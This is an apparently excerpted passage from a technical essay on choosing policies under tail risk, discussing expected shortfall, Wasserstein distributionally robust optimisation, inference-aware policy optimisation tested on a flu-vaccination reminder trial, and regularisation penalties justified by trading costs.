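El Karoui and colleagues note that, in large samples, limiting the variance of an estimate amounts to limiting the width of its confidence interval. Their method is thus closely related to choosing by an upper bound, which has the same weakness, because a policy whose sample contains no disaster also gets a low upper bound. The bound for limited losses does allow for an unseen disaster, but when every policy has the same number of cases, it adds the same margin to every score, so it cannot change which policy comes first.

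### Guarding against nearby distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same caution to the whole distribution. The team chooses a radius ε and minimises the highest risk under any distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the sample. Fonseca and Junca (2025) explain in *Scenario-based Regularization* that when the risk is an average loss and ε is small, this is nearly the same as adding a penalty on how fast the loss changes with small changes in the outcome. For a portfolio, that rate is the size of its weights, so the penalty is on the norm of the weights.

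For ES, the penalty equals the earlier bound on the damage from cases unlike those in use, with ε as the distance and the size of the weights as the sensitivity:

ε × ‖w‖ / (1 − α),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, √(w₁² + … + w_N²), if the team uses ordinary distance between outcomes. This length doubles when all the weights double. It therefore behaves like a penalty with p = 1 and only shifts the runaway, even though the formula contains squares.

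The method may not help a team choose from a menu of policies. If the team measures distance in units of loss, the ES of every policy rises by the same ε/(1 − α), so the ranking does not change. To allow for a loss of 1,000 in one delivery out of 1,000, the radius ε must be about 1, which adds 20 to every score at α = 0.95. The disaster-prone policies with clean samples then score about 22, close to their true ES. But the safe eleventh policy, with a true ES of 2.5, scores about 22.5, so the team still picks a dangerous one. Fonseca and Junca likewise warn that for some problems the method reduces to plain optimisation over the sample.

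The definition of distance also affects tail risk. In one constructed example, two versions of the Wasserstein distance led to decisions with similar average losses on fresh data, but one version consistently allowed larger extreme losses. An alternative is to penalise sensitivity only in scenarios that the team selects, such as past financial crises. In a portfolio test, this improved tail performance on new data. Of the remedies here, this one most directly brings in outcomes missing from the sample, though someone has to think of them first.

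### Choosing policies that can pass a test

Inference-aware policy optimisation, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2025, accounts for the later evaluation when choosing a policy. It looks for policies that balance predicted improvement against the expected z-score of that improvement, which is the improvement divided by its standard error in the later test. A policy that differs greatly from past decisions matches few logged cases, so its test result is noisy. The method therefore keeps treatment probabilities closer to those in the log, especially where outcomes vary a lot or the treatments differ little.

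One test of an inference-aware policy used data from a trial that had sent flu-vaccination reminders to about 680,000 pharmacy patients, with 22 messages and a control group. A model trained on 474,667 patients predicted that giving each patient the apparently best message would raise vaccinations by 20%. On 203,429 held-out patients, the measured gain was 3.5% and not statistically significant. The inference-aware policy achieved a similar gain that was significant at the 95% level.

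The result thus became more certain, but its size barely changed. The plain policy overlapped with only 4.5% of the random assignments, and the inference-aware policy with 7.4%. A more cautious policy overlapped with 36% and achieved half the gain at 99% confidence.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their method's predictions were still far too optimistic. They also appear to have chosen these policies by their results on the held-out patients, which makes the stated confidence somewhat too high. In a simulation of refugee placement where no policy could improve on past assignments, none of the method's policies showed a significant gain.

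All these results concern average outcomes. A version for ES would have to estimate the standard error from the few logged cases in the tail, where overlap is scarcest.

### When the correction makes the choice

One objection to strong correction is that the team's assumptions, rather than its data, determine the choice. Papp and colleagues raise this objection in their 2016 paper on the squared penalty. When cases are few, even a weak penalty produces stable weights, but those weights have almost nothing to do with the observed returns.

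On the menu of three, a team that uses an upper bound more than five standard errors above the estimate picks F, which has the highest estimate, only because F is measured most precisely. With shrinkage and τ above about 2.35, the team picks D. The same data can therefore justify any of the three policies.

But taking the lowest raw score also amounts to assuming an infinite τ, as if each policy's true ES could be anything. Few teams believe that about three versions of the same software. A team that states its τ can at least check it against the spread of earlier policies' results, after subtracting the part due to noise, and can test the resulting choice on fresh cases.

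For investors, the penalty can also represent a real trading cost. *Optimal Liquidation Strategies Regularize Portfolio Selection* (2010) derives the squared penalty from an investor's losses when selling a large position lowers the price in proportion to the amount sold. Caccioli and colleagues extend this to other cases, finding an exponent of p = 3/2 when the price falls with the square root of the amount sold, as it typically does for large orders, and p = 1 when there is a fixed gap between buying and selling prices. The investor can then estimate η from trading records, and a mixture that ignored this cost would be wrong even with unlimited data on returns.

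The reply is weakest where neither past results nor a known cost can determine how strong the correction should be. An investor who has one case per option and needs a strong squared penalty has in effect chosen equal weights, which require no data. A team that has seen 500 harmless deliveries can allow for a one-in-1,000 disaster only by using what it knows about the robots and the building.
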